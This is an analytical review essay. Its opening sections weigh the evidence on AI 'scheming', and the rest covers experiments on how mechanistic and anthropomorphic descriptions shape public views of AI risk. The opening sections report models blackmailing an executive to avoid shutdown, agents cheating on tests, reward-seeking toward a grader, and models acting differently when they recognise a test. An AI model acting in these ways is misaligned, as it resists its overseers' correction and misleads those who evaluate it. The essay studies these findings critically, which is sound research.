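Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worry about several habits in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of unintended goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. In the best-known case, Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and concluded that many of Nim's signs echoed his teachers'.

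The complaint about anecdotes applies most directly to Anthropic's case studies and website incidents, and to the quoted passages of reasoning in the o3 study, which Højmark and colleagues themselves label as cherry-picked. The complaint is weak against the comparison of 87 with 9 percent and against Vaid's experiments, because both compare large groups that differ in one planned way. Since the chimp paper came out, Soubki's and van der Weij's teams have begun to supply theory. Their equations explain why a trait spreads in training, but they don't establish that any model schemes.

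People can attribute too much to a model through their choice of words as well as by going beyond the evidence. "Cheat", "promise" and "reward-seeking" all suggest motives. But Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior changes with what it has learned about the grader, so their result can be stated without mental terms. Nobody tested whether o3 cared about reward or would have tried to seize control of it, so the result doesn't support either conclusion.

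On the role-play account, a model continues whatever story its text suggests, in the voice of a suitable character. The best evidence for this comes from a test in which an AI system at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to shut it down and learns a secret about him. Some models threatened to reveal the secret. Anthropic traced the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Engels and Nanda, two Google DeepMind researchers, call the scenario "highly contrived" in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026). They found that a version of Gemini had acquired the behavior largely by learning to imitate another model's answers. Imitation can therefore produce alarming behavior without any reward training, so the blackmail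 test is poor evidence about what reward training does.

Role-play also fits Vaid's results fairly well, since an agent in a team that accepts cheating may continue the text as a member of such a team would. It fits the o3 results less well. The early and late versions learned from the same documents and faced the same test, so a role-play account must explain why more reward training made the grader's preferences so much more important to the role. Even if an agent is playing a role, its commands can do harm once the harness carries them out, as in the attack on the company's website.

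Some prompts strongly encourage the behavior being tested. Vaid gave agents a test that no correct program could pass, and one sentence about acceptance triggered much of the cheating. The promise test showed o3 documents describing similar dilemmas, then immediately forced it to choose between honesty and finishing the task. Percentages from such tests don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. This objection is weaker when the encouragement is something agents would ordinarily encounter, and many software teams do accept code once it passes the tests. The objection is weakest for the October website cases, because Anthropic had not intended the actions.

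Artificial tests can also make models look safer than they are, if the models recognize that they are being tested. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, two versions of Olmo differed only by about three weeks of reward training, and the later one said roughly twice as often that it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues saw this problem in their own work when one model identified the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead.

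## Do mechanistic descriptions reduce the mind people attribute to a model?

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, found that a short explanation of next-word prediction barely changed how much mind people saw in language models, whereas a video that presented the models as companions increased it. People who give such explanations often hope that the listener will stop seeing a mind in the chatbot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots like people, recommends a similar approach, teaching the public how AI systems produce their output. It cites the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who advises stepping back from the conversation now and then to recall how these systems work.

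### Machines, tools and companions

In November 2024 Chen and colleagues recruited 470 adults in the United States who said they had at most basic knowledge of AI, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group watched no video. The other three each watched a different video, less than five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, a division based loosely on Dennett's three stances. All three videos had the same narrator, similar animations and a passage on how models learn from large amounts of text.

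In the machine video, the narrator explained next-word prediction and sampling. Viewers considered how they would complete "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." and which words had helped them decide. They then learned that a model also uses these words as clues and might continue with "beach" or "waterpark". The tool video gave examples of useful tasks and advice on writing requests. The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and showed the model as a robot figure instead of a box.

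Everyone then rated, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly), how capable language models are of 40 things, including doing computations, having intentions and getting hungry. The companion group averaged 2.76, and the other three groups together averaged 2.40. The companion video had mentioned or implied five of the 40 capacities, such as having a personality. The difference remained when the researchers left those five out, so viewers had apparently drawn conclusions beyond what the video conveyed.

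*Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier paper on the same experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues, gives an average for each group. It sorts the capacities into "body" (such as getting hungry, but also having intentions), "heart" (such as feeling embarrassed or telling right from wrong) and "mind" (such as remembering things).

| Video | Body | Heart | Mind | Overall |
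|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.89 |
| Machine | 1.46 | 2.40 | 4.54 | 2.80 |
| Tool | 1.57 | 2.58 | 4.55 | 2.90 |
| Companion | 2.00 | 3.05 | 5.05 | 3.37 |

(The overall averages are higher than 2.76 and 2.40 because the two papers sort the capacities differently and then give each category equal weight.)

The machine group has the lowest average in every column, but its differences from the no-video group are small enough to be due to chance. The overall difference is 0.09 points, and judging by the standard errors in the paper, the machine video's true effect could plausibly range from a reduction of about 0.3 points to an increase of about 0.1. The companion video's increase of 0.48 points corresponds to an effect size of roughly 0.6. Chen and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of about 0.5, so their experiment is good evidence against a large reduction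 but could easily have missed a small one.

The machine video did change other answers. People who had seen it rated their overall feelings about language models at 4.98 on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, compared with 4.48 for people who had seen no video. They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). The narrator's enthusiasm probably doesn't explain the warmer feelings, because all three scripts said language models were having a "huge impact" but Chen and colleagues report a reliable improvement only for the machine video. Perhaps people like a technology better once someone has explained it. The question about feelings did not mention danger, so the answers don't show whether viewers had become less worried about AI.

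Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings. Their confidence averaged 4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 in the no-video group. An explanation can apparently make people more confident in an opinion without changing it much.

### Why did the explanation change so little?

Most people already thought that language models have no feelings. Outside the companion group, the average rating was 1.62 for emotional capacities and 1.12 for physiological ones, so no video could have lowered the ratings much. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes earlier research that similarly found people attribute less experience (the capacity to feel) than agency (the capacity to think and act) to AI systems, and disagree more about agency.

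This can't explain the cognitive ratings, which averaged 4.47 outside the companion group and had plenty of room to fall. An explanation of next-word prediction gives no reason to lower some of them, such as the rating for doing computations. But people who say "it only predicts words" usually mean to deny that the model reasons or has intelligence, and both were on the list. The averages show no sign that viewers of the machine video drew that conclusion.

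The tool video may also have changed little because participants already knew its content. Only two of the 470 had never heard of ChatGPT, and more than nine in ten had a university degree. However, Chen and colleagues deliberately selected people who knew little about AI, and they do not report asking anyone beforehand about next-word prediction. It seems more likely that people think of a chatbot as a machine by default, whether or not they know how it works. The tool video would then still change little, because only the companion video would give viewers a new idea of what a model is.

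If so, the explanation might have a larger effect on people who start with different beliefs. Someone who already talks to a chatbot as a friend has more beliefs for a mechanistic description to contradict, but the experiment included almost no such people. Only 12 participants had ever used Replika, an app that sells AI companions, and hardly any used it regularly.

The content of the machine video may also have mattered. The narrator said that language models "simply predict what word comes next", which comes close to "just", but he never said that they lack understanding, intentions or anything else. Parts of the script even suggested that models do understand. The script used the term "context understanding" for one stage of the process, and it compared *attention*, the operation by which a model weighs the earlier words, to the way viewers had picked out clues in the sentence about summer.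 A comprehension question for this group asked which mechanism language models use "to understand the context of a sentence". A viewer could reasonably have concluded that predicting words is how a model understands.

The machine video therefore tests a mechanistic description that is barely deflationary. Chen and colleagues' result does not show how the ratings would have been affected by the definition of a stochastic parrot, which denies outright that meaning plays any part.

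### Saying what a machine lacks

An experiment with a robot suggests that an outright denial can have a much larger effect. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) had 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 spend about 12 minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot that mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An adult interrupted 14 times. For half of the children, the interruptions had nothing to do with robots. After the story, for example, the adult remarked that fairytales often feature dragons and wizards. The adult told the other children about human capacities that Nao lacks, explaining that someone had put the story into Nao's computer beforehand and that robots can only say what is in their computer.

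| Measure | Unrelated comments | Comments on what Nao lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike traits, scale close to the adult's comments (1–5) | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Humanlike traits, separate scale (1–5) | 3.53 | 2.22 |
| Seems alive (1–5) | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Position between human (1) and machine (9) | 5.03 | 6.00 |
| Trust in Nao (1–5) | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness to Nao (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.75 (no reliable difference) |

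The difference in the first row is very large, with an effect size of about 3. Some of it probably comes from children repeating what they had just heard, since van Straten and colleagues acknowledge that the questions on that scale closely matched it. When the children placed Nao on a line between a human and a machine, the effect size was about 0.6, which is still larger than any reduction the machine video is likely to have produced.

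Van Straten and colleagues contrast their result with three earlier studies in which researchers had mainly shown children that a robot was a machine. In one, children learned about the robot's technology and controlled it themselves, but still felt companionship towards it. In another, they watched someone program the robot and still attributed feelings and free will to it. In the third, children's view of the robot's mental abilities did not differ by whether an adult had introduced it as a machine or as a friend.

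Van Straten and colleagues think this happened because children see no contradiction in a robot having a mind even though people built and control it. If so, learning how the robot works gives them no reason to change their view of its mind. Adults who watched the machine video may have reasoned the same way, and a philosopher who thinks a mind could consist of computation would agree with them. Information about how a machine works can still change people's views when it bears directly on a particular capacity. For instance, children consider a robot less autonomous when they can see a person operating it, presumably because they can tell who is making the decisions.

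Eight-year-olds with a dancing robot are only loosely comparable to adults judging ChatGPT. The children's ratings also started much higher, so they had more room to fall. A closer test would show adults the machine video with and without an added sentence saying that the model therefore understands nothing.

Even a successful denial may change what people say about a machine more than how they respond to it. The children who heard about Nao's limitations trusted it less but felt about as close to it as the others. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, thinks the impression of talking to a conscious being may be like a persistent illusion, which people can reject on reflection but still experience. This doesn't explain the machine video's small effect, because the participants were reflecting on a questionnaire and had not just been talking to a chatbot. The illusion would matter more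 in a real conversation, where the chatbot's behavior competes with what the user has learned about it. In a small Korean study that Comșa describes, people were more inclined to see consciousness in chatbots that expressed emotion or reflected on their own thinking, and less inclined to see it in those that displayed a lot of knowledge.

### Does the explanation change how people use a model?

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants, again with a no-video group, to test whether the videos affected how much people relied on a model's answers. Participants answered eight obscure factual questions, each with two possible answers. With each question they saw a response from "Theta", a fictitious language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its responses contradicted themselves. For example, one response included both the claim that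 food takes about 7 seconds to reach the stomach and the claim that it stays in the esophagus for around 30 seconds. The researchers measured reliance by how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

On average, the videos made no difference to reliance. Participants in all four groups agreed with Theta between 74 and 77 percent of the time. They agreed less often when a response contradicted itself, and this drop was larger among people who had seen the machine video:

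| Theta's response | Agreement, all participants | Agreement, machine group |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 85% | 87% |
| Contradicts itself | 62% | 57% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that presenting models as machines may encourage skepticism. But the skepticism was selective, since the machine group agreed with consistent responses at least as often as everyone else. The machine description may have led people to read more closely rather than to distrust the model in general.

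Noticing contradictions did not help participants answer correctly in this experiment. Theta contradicted itself as often when it was right as when it was wrong, so participants got about 45 percent of the questions right whether or not its response was consistent. Noticing a contradiction should be more useful in ordinary life if, as seems likely, real chatbots contradict themselves more often when they are wrong. But the machine video gave people no extra protection against consistent false answers.

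The participants also rated ten of the original 40 capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings, and the machine video's effect had not reliably changed. Cognitive ratings were 5.22, compared with 5.58 for the same capacities nine months earlier. Ratings for free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness stayed at about 2.2. Chen and colleagues wonder whether growing familiarity lowered the cognitive ratings. That is possible, but they had also switched from selecting participants by self-reported knowledge of AI to selecting them by how often they used language models, so the samples are not quite comparable.

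Some participants answered the factual questions before rating the capacities, and others after. Among viewers of the companion video, those who had already seen Theta's responses gave cognitive ratings of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not. In the tool group, the figures were 4.79 and 5.33. Watching a model make mistakes may therefore lower people's opinion of its abilities more than learning how it works does. The evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers found no reliable difference when they combined the video groups, and Theta was designed to be far less reliable than a normal chatbot.

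People who rated Theta's cognitive capacities higher also relied on it more, but their ratings of its emotional capacities did not predict reliance. People who saw more mind in a model also did not always trust it more. In the first study, the companion group trusted the output of language models less than the tool group did (4.31 against 4.77). Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) studied this in an experiment with 410 people, reported in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. According to Comșa, they found that people who attribute consciousness to a model may be less willing to follow its advice. If people rely on a model because they think it is competent, convincing them that it has no feelings will not make them check its answers.

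Two experiments from 2026 used lessons longer than a five-minute video. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played a language model going through training. They scored higher on AI literacy than a control group, with an effect size of about 0.6. Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but the control group's fell almost as much, from 4.91 to 4.54, so the role-play does not seem to have reduced trust any further. Trust may have fallen in both groups because both had learned about AI's limitations.

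*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a better result from a two-hour school workshop. Two days later, students solved six science problems with a language model's help, and those who had attended managed their use of the model better than those who had not. The workshop covered how models generate text, why their answers can be wrong and why a fluent response still needs checking. Students also practiced staying in charge of the exchange. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these parts. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the central lesson for the public is that fluent text does not demonstrate understanding, feelings or reliability. The narrator of the machine video never mentioned this lesson.

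## Does wording alone change concern about AI risk?

Using words like "thinks" in one set of articles does not seem to change readers' concern about AI much, although a small effect on fear of losing control is still possible. Many writers assume that such words matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, for example, concludes that descriptions of AI influence how people understand it and which roles they allow it in society. Hou and colleagues tested part of this assumption between January and May 2026 on 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science.

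### Taking "thinks" out of an article

Hou and colleagues edited six published explainers, three about language models and three about systems that recommend films and products, into two versions each. The anthropomorphic version used verbs normally used about people and presented the AI as the one acting. The plain version used more neutral verbs or presented the AI as a tool that somebody uses. One article describes models that fail at addition for a long time during training and then start getting it right. In the anthropomorphic version, the models "have an epiphany, as if a lightbulb had switched on". In the plain version, their accuracy is "consistently low before all of a sudden improving".

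The two articles differed in content as well as wording. The anthropomorphic one presents research on how models think as a step towards "controlling future models", while the plain one presents it as a step towards "improving the reliability of future models". Because the questionnaire included questions about losing control, this difference could make the effect of wording look larger than it is.

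Participants answered questions before and after reading their text. A fifth group read unedited excerpts about catastrophic risk, including Geoffrey Hinton's warnings on leaving Google and Anthropic's blackmail test. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. That removed 25 of the 200 people who read the anthropomorphic text about language models and 38 of the 200 who read the plain one. Uneven losses like these can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

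The table gives the average change in each group, on five-point scales. Positive numbers mean more concern about losing control, more confidence in safety testing, or a more favorable view of AI's effect on society.

| Text | Readers | Loss of control | Safety testing | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, anthropomorphic | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
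| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Catastrophic risk | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The two versions of each text had similar effects. The articles about catastrophe made people view AI's effect on society much less favorably and lowered their confidence in safety testing, so a single session was enough to change some opinions.

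Concern about losing control appears to have fallen in every group, even among people who had just read about catastrophe. This is almost certainly because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, to avoid repetition. Beforehand, participants said whether they agreed that AI systems can influence people's opinions, which is hard to deny. Afterwards, they considered whether humans might be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI. The change within the risk group was inconclusive, but the questions differed too much for it to show much about whether the articles raised this fear.

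Comparing the groups is fairer, because everyone answered the same questions. Concern fell by 0.14 points among people who read about catastrophe and by about 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. Judging by the p-values in the paper, that gap is roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The gap between the catastrophe readers and the language-model readers is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hou and colleagues do not report a test of either comparison, but the larger gap is far too large to be due to chance. The risk articles probably left people more afraid of losing control than an article about film recommendations would have.

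The subject of an article also seems to have affected concern more than its wording did. People who read about language models were afterwards about half a standard deviation more concerned than those who read about recommendation systems, whichever version they read. Part of this difference may again come from the questions. One of the three asked whether AI may act in ways that nobody fully understands, and attentive readers of the language-model text would be inclined to agree, because both versions stress that nobody fully understands these models.

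### How strong is the evidence for no effect?

Hou and colleagues used *Bayes factors* because a conventional significance test can't distinguish good evidence that wording has no effect from a lack of evidence either way. A Bayes factor compares how probable the observed data would be under two hypotheses, here that the wording has no effect and that it has some effect. A value of 7 in favor of no effect means that the data are seven times as probable if the wording has no effect as if it has some. By the convention they follow, a value above 3 is moderate evidence, a value above 10 is strong evidence, and a value between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive.

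To calculate one, researchers have to specify how large the effect might be if there is one. Hou and colleagues used a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation, written τ, of 0.5 points for five-point scales. If *D* is the observed difference between two groups and *s* is its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance), the Bayes factor in favor of no effect is approximately:

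√(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−½ × (D/s)² × τ²/(τ² + s²))

For language models and loss of control, D is 0.12 points, and the reported p-value implies that s is about 0.078. The first part of the formula is 6.5, which is large because, under the hypothesis of "some effect", much of the probability was on big differences that didn't appear. The second part is 0.31, which is below 1 because the observed difference was not zero. The product of the two parts is 2.0, close to the 1.94 that Hou and colleagues report.

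| Outcome | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 |
| Safety testing | 3.08 | 6.09 | 7.96 |
| Effect on society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 |
| Replacement of human work | 3.28 | 8.76 | 9.17 |
| Blame placed on the AI for harm | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 |
| Whether AI will match human teachers | 0.63 | 3.76 | 1.78 |

With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the question about teachers. For language models alone, it favored no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on the other six, including loss of control.

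The combined figure of 7.14 for loss of control is weaker evidence about language models than it looks. Compared with plain wording, anthropomorphic wording left people who read about language models 0.12 points more concerned, as its critics would predict, but left people who read about recommendation systems 0.06 points less concerned. These differences average out to nearly zero. The contrast between the technologies may be due to chance, as its Bayes factor was also inconclusive, but the 1.94 is the more relevant figure for someone worried about how journalists describe chatbots.

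The choice of τ also favors a finding of no effect, because it is easier to find evidence against an effect if one expects it to be large. Hou and colleagues describe 0.5 points as small but meaningful, but on this measure it is about 0.7 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. When Hou and colleagues halved τ as a check, the figure for language models fell to 1.09, which favors neither side, and the figure for recommendation systems fell from 4.88 to 2.58, which is inconclusive. Their result for AI's effect on society held up better, at 3.43 for language models.

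How small an effect could the language-model groups have detected? With the usual 5 percent threshold for significance and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect, the smallest is:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/175 + 1/162) = 2.80 × 0.109 ≈ 0.3

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. On the loss-of-control scale, 0.3 standard deviations is about 0.22 points. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 390 people in each group.

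The observed difference of 0.12 points has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.27. The experiment is therefore good evidence that replacing "thinks" with "processes" does not cause a large, immediate change in people's views of AI, but it can't show whether the wording has a modest effect on fear of losing control or none. Hou and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation and add that even small effects could matter if very large numbers of people read such descriptions, or read them for years.

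They also looked for an effect in the other direction, of concern on wording. Before and after the reading, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted the anthropomorphic phrases in their descriptions. People used more of these phrases after reading about catastrophe. For the language-model texts, there was strong evidence that the change did not differ between the two versions. Frightening stories about AI may lead people to talk about it as if it were a person, rather than such talk making them afraid. But the evidence is thin, because the two pictures differed and the Bayes factor printed for the catastrophe group, 2.671, is below their own threshold for moderate evidence, although they call it strong.

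### Headlines about danger

An effect of 0.27 points, the top of that confidence interval, would be about as large as the effect of telling people outright that AI might cause a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines with opening sentences, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news stories in the style of the New York Times. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study, and by 0.25 points on the same scale when the researchers repeated the study with 4,800 new participants in June 2024.

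Even this effect depended somewhat on the questionnaire. On a ten-point version of the same scale, the increase was 0.31 points, a smaller share of the scale, and it was no longer reliable once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. Participants in every group, including those who read the headlines about catastrophe, thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than existential ones.

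These headlines changed the content of what people read about AI, while Hou and colleagues tried to change only the style. The two experiments used different questions, so their numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, a few lines about danger had a measurable effect, while the effect of seven or eight pages of anthropomorphic prose was hard to distinguish from zero. Content therefore probably influences public fear more than wording does.

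### Trust and blame

Other experiments on wording measured trust or blame instead of perceived risk. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote short pitches for 16 imaginary products, such as a personal assistant and an app that diagnoses skin problems. The 954 participants, mostly from South Africa and Britain, saw the products in pairs, one described in anthropomorphic language and the other in plain language, and chose which they would trust more. Emily Bender, a co-author, has long warned against anthropomorphic language.

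Participants chose the anthropomorphic description 51 percent of the time, so they showed no reliable preference. They favored it more for some kinds of product, notably personal assistants and recommendation systems, but this pattern differed between the two rounds of the study. Participants had to choose one description, and many said they had picked the lesser of two evils. The experiment could therefore show which description people preferred, but not whether both had put them off.

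The participants' comments bear more directly on deflationary descriptions. The plain version described an assistant called Cameron as using "automatic pattern matching" rather than "artificial intelligence". One participant wrote that, with personal data, "I'd trust it more than any AI". Another expected a legal program to be more accurate because its description did not mention neural networks. Both thought the product was something other than AI; they had not concluded that AI is harmless. Inie and colleagues report only a few such comments, but the comments suggest that "it's just statistics" could reassure someone without changing their opinion of AI.

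Wording may matter more to people who know little about the technology, which is the main claim of Petersen and Almor (2025) in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They gave 122 students in South Carolina a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose bad medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the company was more prominent. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were on a scale from 1 to 100.

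The average blame placed on the AI was almost identical for the two wordings, at 49.9 and 49.1. But the ratings were scattered, with clusters at 0, 50 and 100, so the averages describe few of the students. In a statistical model that allowed for this, casting the AI as an agent increased the blame it received from students with little experience of AI, but not from more experienced students (p = 0.032). Petersen and Almor argue that inexperienced readers have no idea of their own about how an AI works, so they accept the one the sentence implies.

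The idea is plausible, but the evidence is fragile. Results like this one, with a p-value of 0.032 from 122 people after 35 others were excluded, often fail to replicate. Petersen and Almor also conclude that the agent wording shifted blame away from the company, although the company's average rating was slightly higher with that wording (72 against 69). Both versions kept the name "Dr. A.I.", which already suggests a human doctor. Hou and colleagues also asked about blame, in a much larger sample of people without technical training, and their combined results favored no effect. However, they did not report splitting that sample by experience, so they could have missed an effect confined to novices.

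Two German experiments from August 2025 come closest to supporting the suspicion that mechanical descriptions make people less worried. In the first, reported in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. The article focused on either progress or risks, and in both cases it portrayed the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither.

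| Article | No added description | Precise and objective |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 0 (baseline) | +0.48 |
| Progress | +0.43 | +0.43 |

When the article was about risks, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, or a little over 0.4 standard deviations. When the article was hopeful, the description did not raise trust. Silva Luna and colleagues had predicted the reverse. They suggest that readers who had just learned about risks found the description reassuring because people tend to expect machines to be systematic and accurate.

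The advantage did not appear in a real conversation. In the second experiment, 868 people chatted with either "Kai", which had a human face and a warm manner, or "InfoBot", which had a picture of a computer chip and gave concise answers. They trusted the two about equally but felt a stronger personal connection with Kai. Both experiments had inattentive participants. The original rule excluded anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions, which would have removed about three-quarters of each sample, so the researchers adopted a looser rule before analyzing the data.

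Calling a machine "precise and objective" also praises it, so this description is nearly the opposite of calling it a parrot. Both descriptions deny the machine a personality, but "precise and objective" implies that its answers are reliable, while "parrot" implies that nobody should rely on them. Higher trust ratings also don't show that readers were less afraid. Silva Luna and colleagues measured fear, but they analyzed it as an effect of the risk or progress article, not of the machine-like description.

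### "It doesn't think" and "it's only autocomplete"

An article that calls a language model "only autocomplete" goes further than one that just avoids the word "thinks". The plain text in Hou's experiment describes a language model as an algorithm for finding patterns, and it says that nobody fully knows how such models work. A reader could still suppose that the algorithm understands what it writes, or that it might one day get out of control. A person who calls a chatbot "only autocomplete" is claiming that we do know how it works and that there is nothing more to it. The plain text might make a reader uneasy, while the slogan might reassure the same reader.

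| What the writer does | Invented example | Tested for its effect on perceived AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids anthropomorphic language | "The model outputs an answer." | Yes, by Hou and colleagues |
| Explains the mechanism | "The model outputs an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word." | Apparently not |
| Explains the mechanism and denies anything more | "That is all it does. It understands nothing and wants nothing." | Apparently not |

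The video Chen and colleagues used belongs in the second row, but they asked people about mental capacities, trust and general feelings rather than danger. For the third row, there seems to be no published experiment that adds the deflationary claim to a description of a language model and then measures how much harm people expect.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organization that studies how to communicate about social issues, came closest to testing this, before most people had talked to a chatbot. It wanted a definition of AI that advocates could use. In a pilot survey described in its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people rated statements such as "AI can develop a consciousness", read one of five definitions and rated the statements again. All the definitions described AI as a way of processing large amounts of data, mostly by finding patterns.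 One added that AI lacks "awareness or consciousness like humans do", and another that it cannot "make meaning" as humans can.

Of the five definitions, two worked best at getting people to think of AI more as pattern-finding and less as something conscious. One denied that AI is aware, and the other only called it a computer process for identifying patterns. This suggests that the denial may be unnecessary. However, the pilot had no group that answered twice without reading a definition, so some of the change could come from repeating the questions. The definition that said AI cannot make meaning, the closest of the five to the stochastic parrot, was not among the best two.

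The FrameWorks Institute then tested the simple definition in a larger survey of 1,557 people, with and without the clause about awareness, and included a group that read nothing. This is nearly the right design for testing whether wording alone changes concern about AI risk, but the survey's purpose was to improve understanding of AI and increase support for policies against harm, and the messages in this series of surveys focused on bias. Someone can support a law against biased software without expecting AI to escape human control. The definitions also covered AI in general and did not mention predicting words.

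In a more recent experiment, reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 500 participants cards about the risks of asking language models for health information. Some of these participants also saw cards explaining why the models make errors. The risk cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with a standard one-line disclaimer. Zhou and colleagues had predicted that explaining the mechanism would lower trust further, but in their summary of the results they mention a further drop only from cards written specifically about health. This experiment also measured trust in a chatbot's answers, which people can lose without fearing any harm beyond wrong answers.

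### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Four groups would each read a text of the same length about the same language model:

- **Uses:** what people do with the model, such as drafting letters and writing code.
- **Mechanism:** the same, with a paragraph on next-word prediction.
- **Mechanism and denial:** the same again, with a few sentences saying that this is *all* the model does, and that it has no understanding and no goals.
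- **Risk:** a warning about loss of control, to check that the questions can detect a change.

Comparing the second text with the first would isolate the effect of explaining the mechanism, and comparing the third with the second would isolate the effect of "only". The second text would need a few neutral sentences in place of the third's denials, so that both were the same length. None of the first three texts should call the model mysterious, since that may be frightening in itself.

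Participants would rate their concern about loss of control, misuse, job losses and false information separately, because a deflationary description could lower one fear and raise another. They would also say how much they think the model understands and whether they think it has goals. If the description did not change those answers, a lack of effect on fear would show only that readers had ignored it or not believed it.

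To detect an effect of size *d*, each group needs about 2 × (2.80/*d*)² people, which gives 392 for an effect of 0.2 and 1,568 for an effect of 0.1. Asking the same questions before the reading would lower these numbers. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at *r*, adjusting for the earlier ones multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, the 392 would fall to about 200. Hou and colleagues avoided repeating most of their questions, presumably because people like to look consistent. Asking the questions a week before the reading would reduce that problem without making the two sets of answers hard to compare.

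Petersen and Almor's result is a reason to recruit enough people with little experience of AI. That would be expensive, because detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of that size in the whole sample. The researchers could also send some participants a short reminder of their text every few days for a month, which would be closer to how people encounter slogans. At the end, they should tell the denial group about reward training and tools, which that group's text would have left out.

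If none of the ratings changed, and the confidence intervals excluded an effect of 0.2 in either direction, then hearing "it's only autocomplete" for a few weeks would be a poor explanation for anyone's lack of concern.

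## Does an AI that seems autonomous also seem more dangerous?

An AI that seems autonomous does seem more dangerous, but only slightly. The usual suspicion about deflationary descriptions is that a phrase such as "just autocomplete" makes people see less agency in a chatbot, meaning less capacity to choose aims and act on them, and that they therefore fear it less. Mechanistic explanations have barely changed how much mind people attribute to a model, and changes of wording have had little detectable effect on fear, but neither result shows whether seeing less agency makes people less afraid. Researchers can test that separately by telling people outright that a machine acts on its own.

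If each link is roughly proportional, the two effects multiply:

change in fear = change in perceived agency × change in fear per unit of perceived agency

A weak second link would therefore limit how much even a very persuasive description could calm anyone.

### An assistant called Corion

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,702 American adults. The researchers described a fictional assistant called Corion to participants, varying its autonomy (the capacity to govern itself) and its sentience (the capacity to sense and feel). In a pilot study, people associated autonomy with free will, independence from others and changing one's own goals, which is close to what "agency" means in the supposed chain.

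The 254 participants in Experiment 1 all read that Corion does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. In one version, Corion could turn itself on at any time, and when a cool breeze came through the room, it abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the other version, Corion was off when the breeze came and stayed off until someone needed a new calculation.

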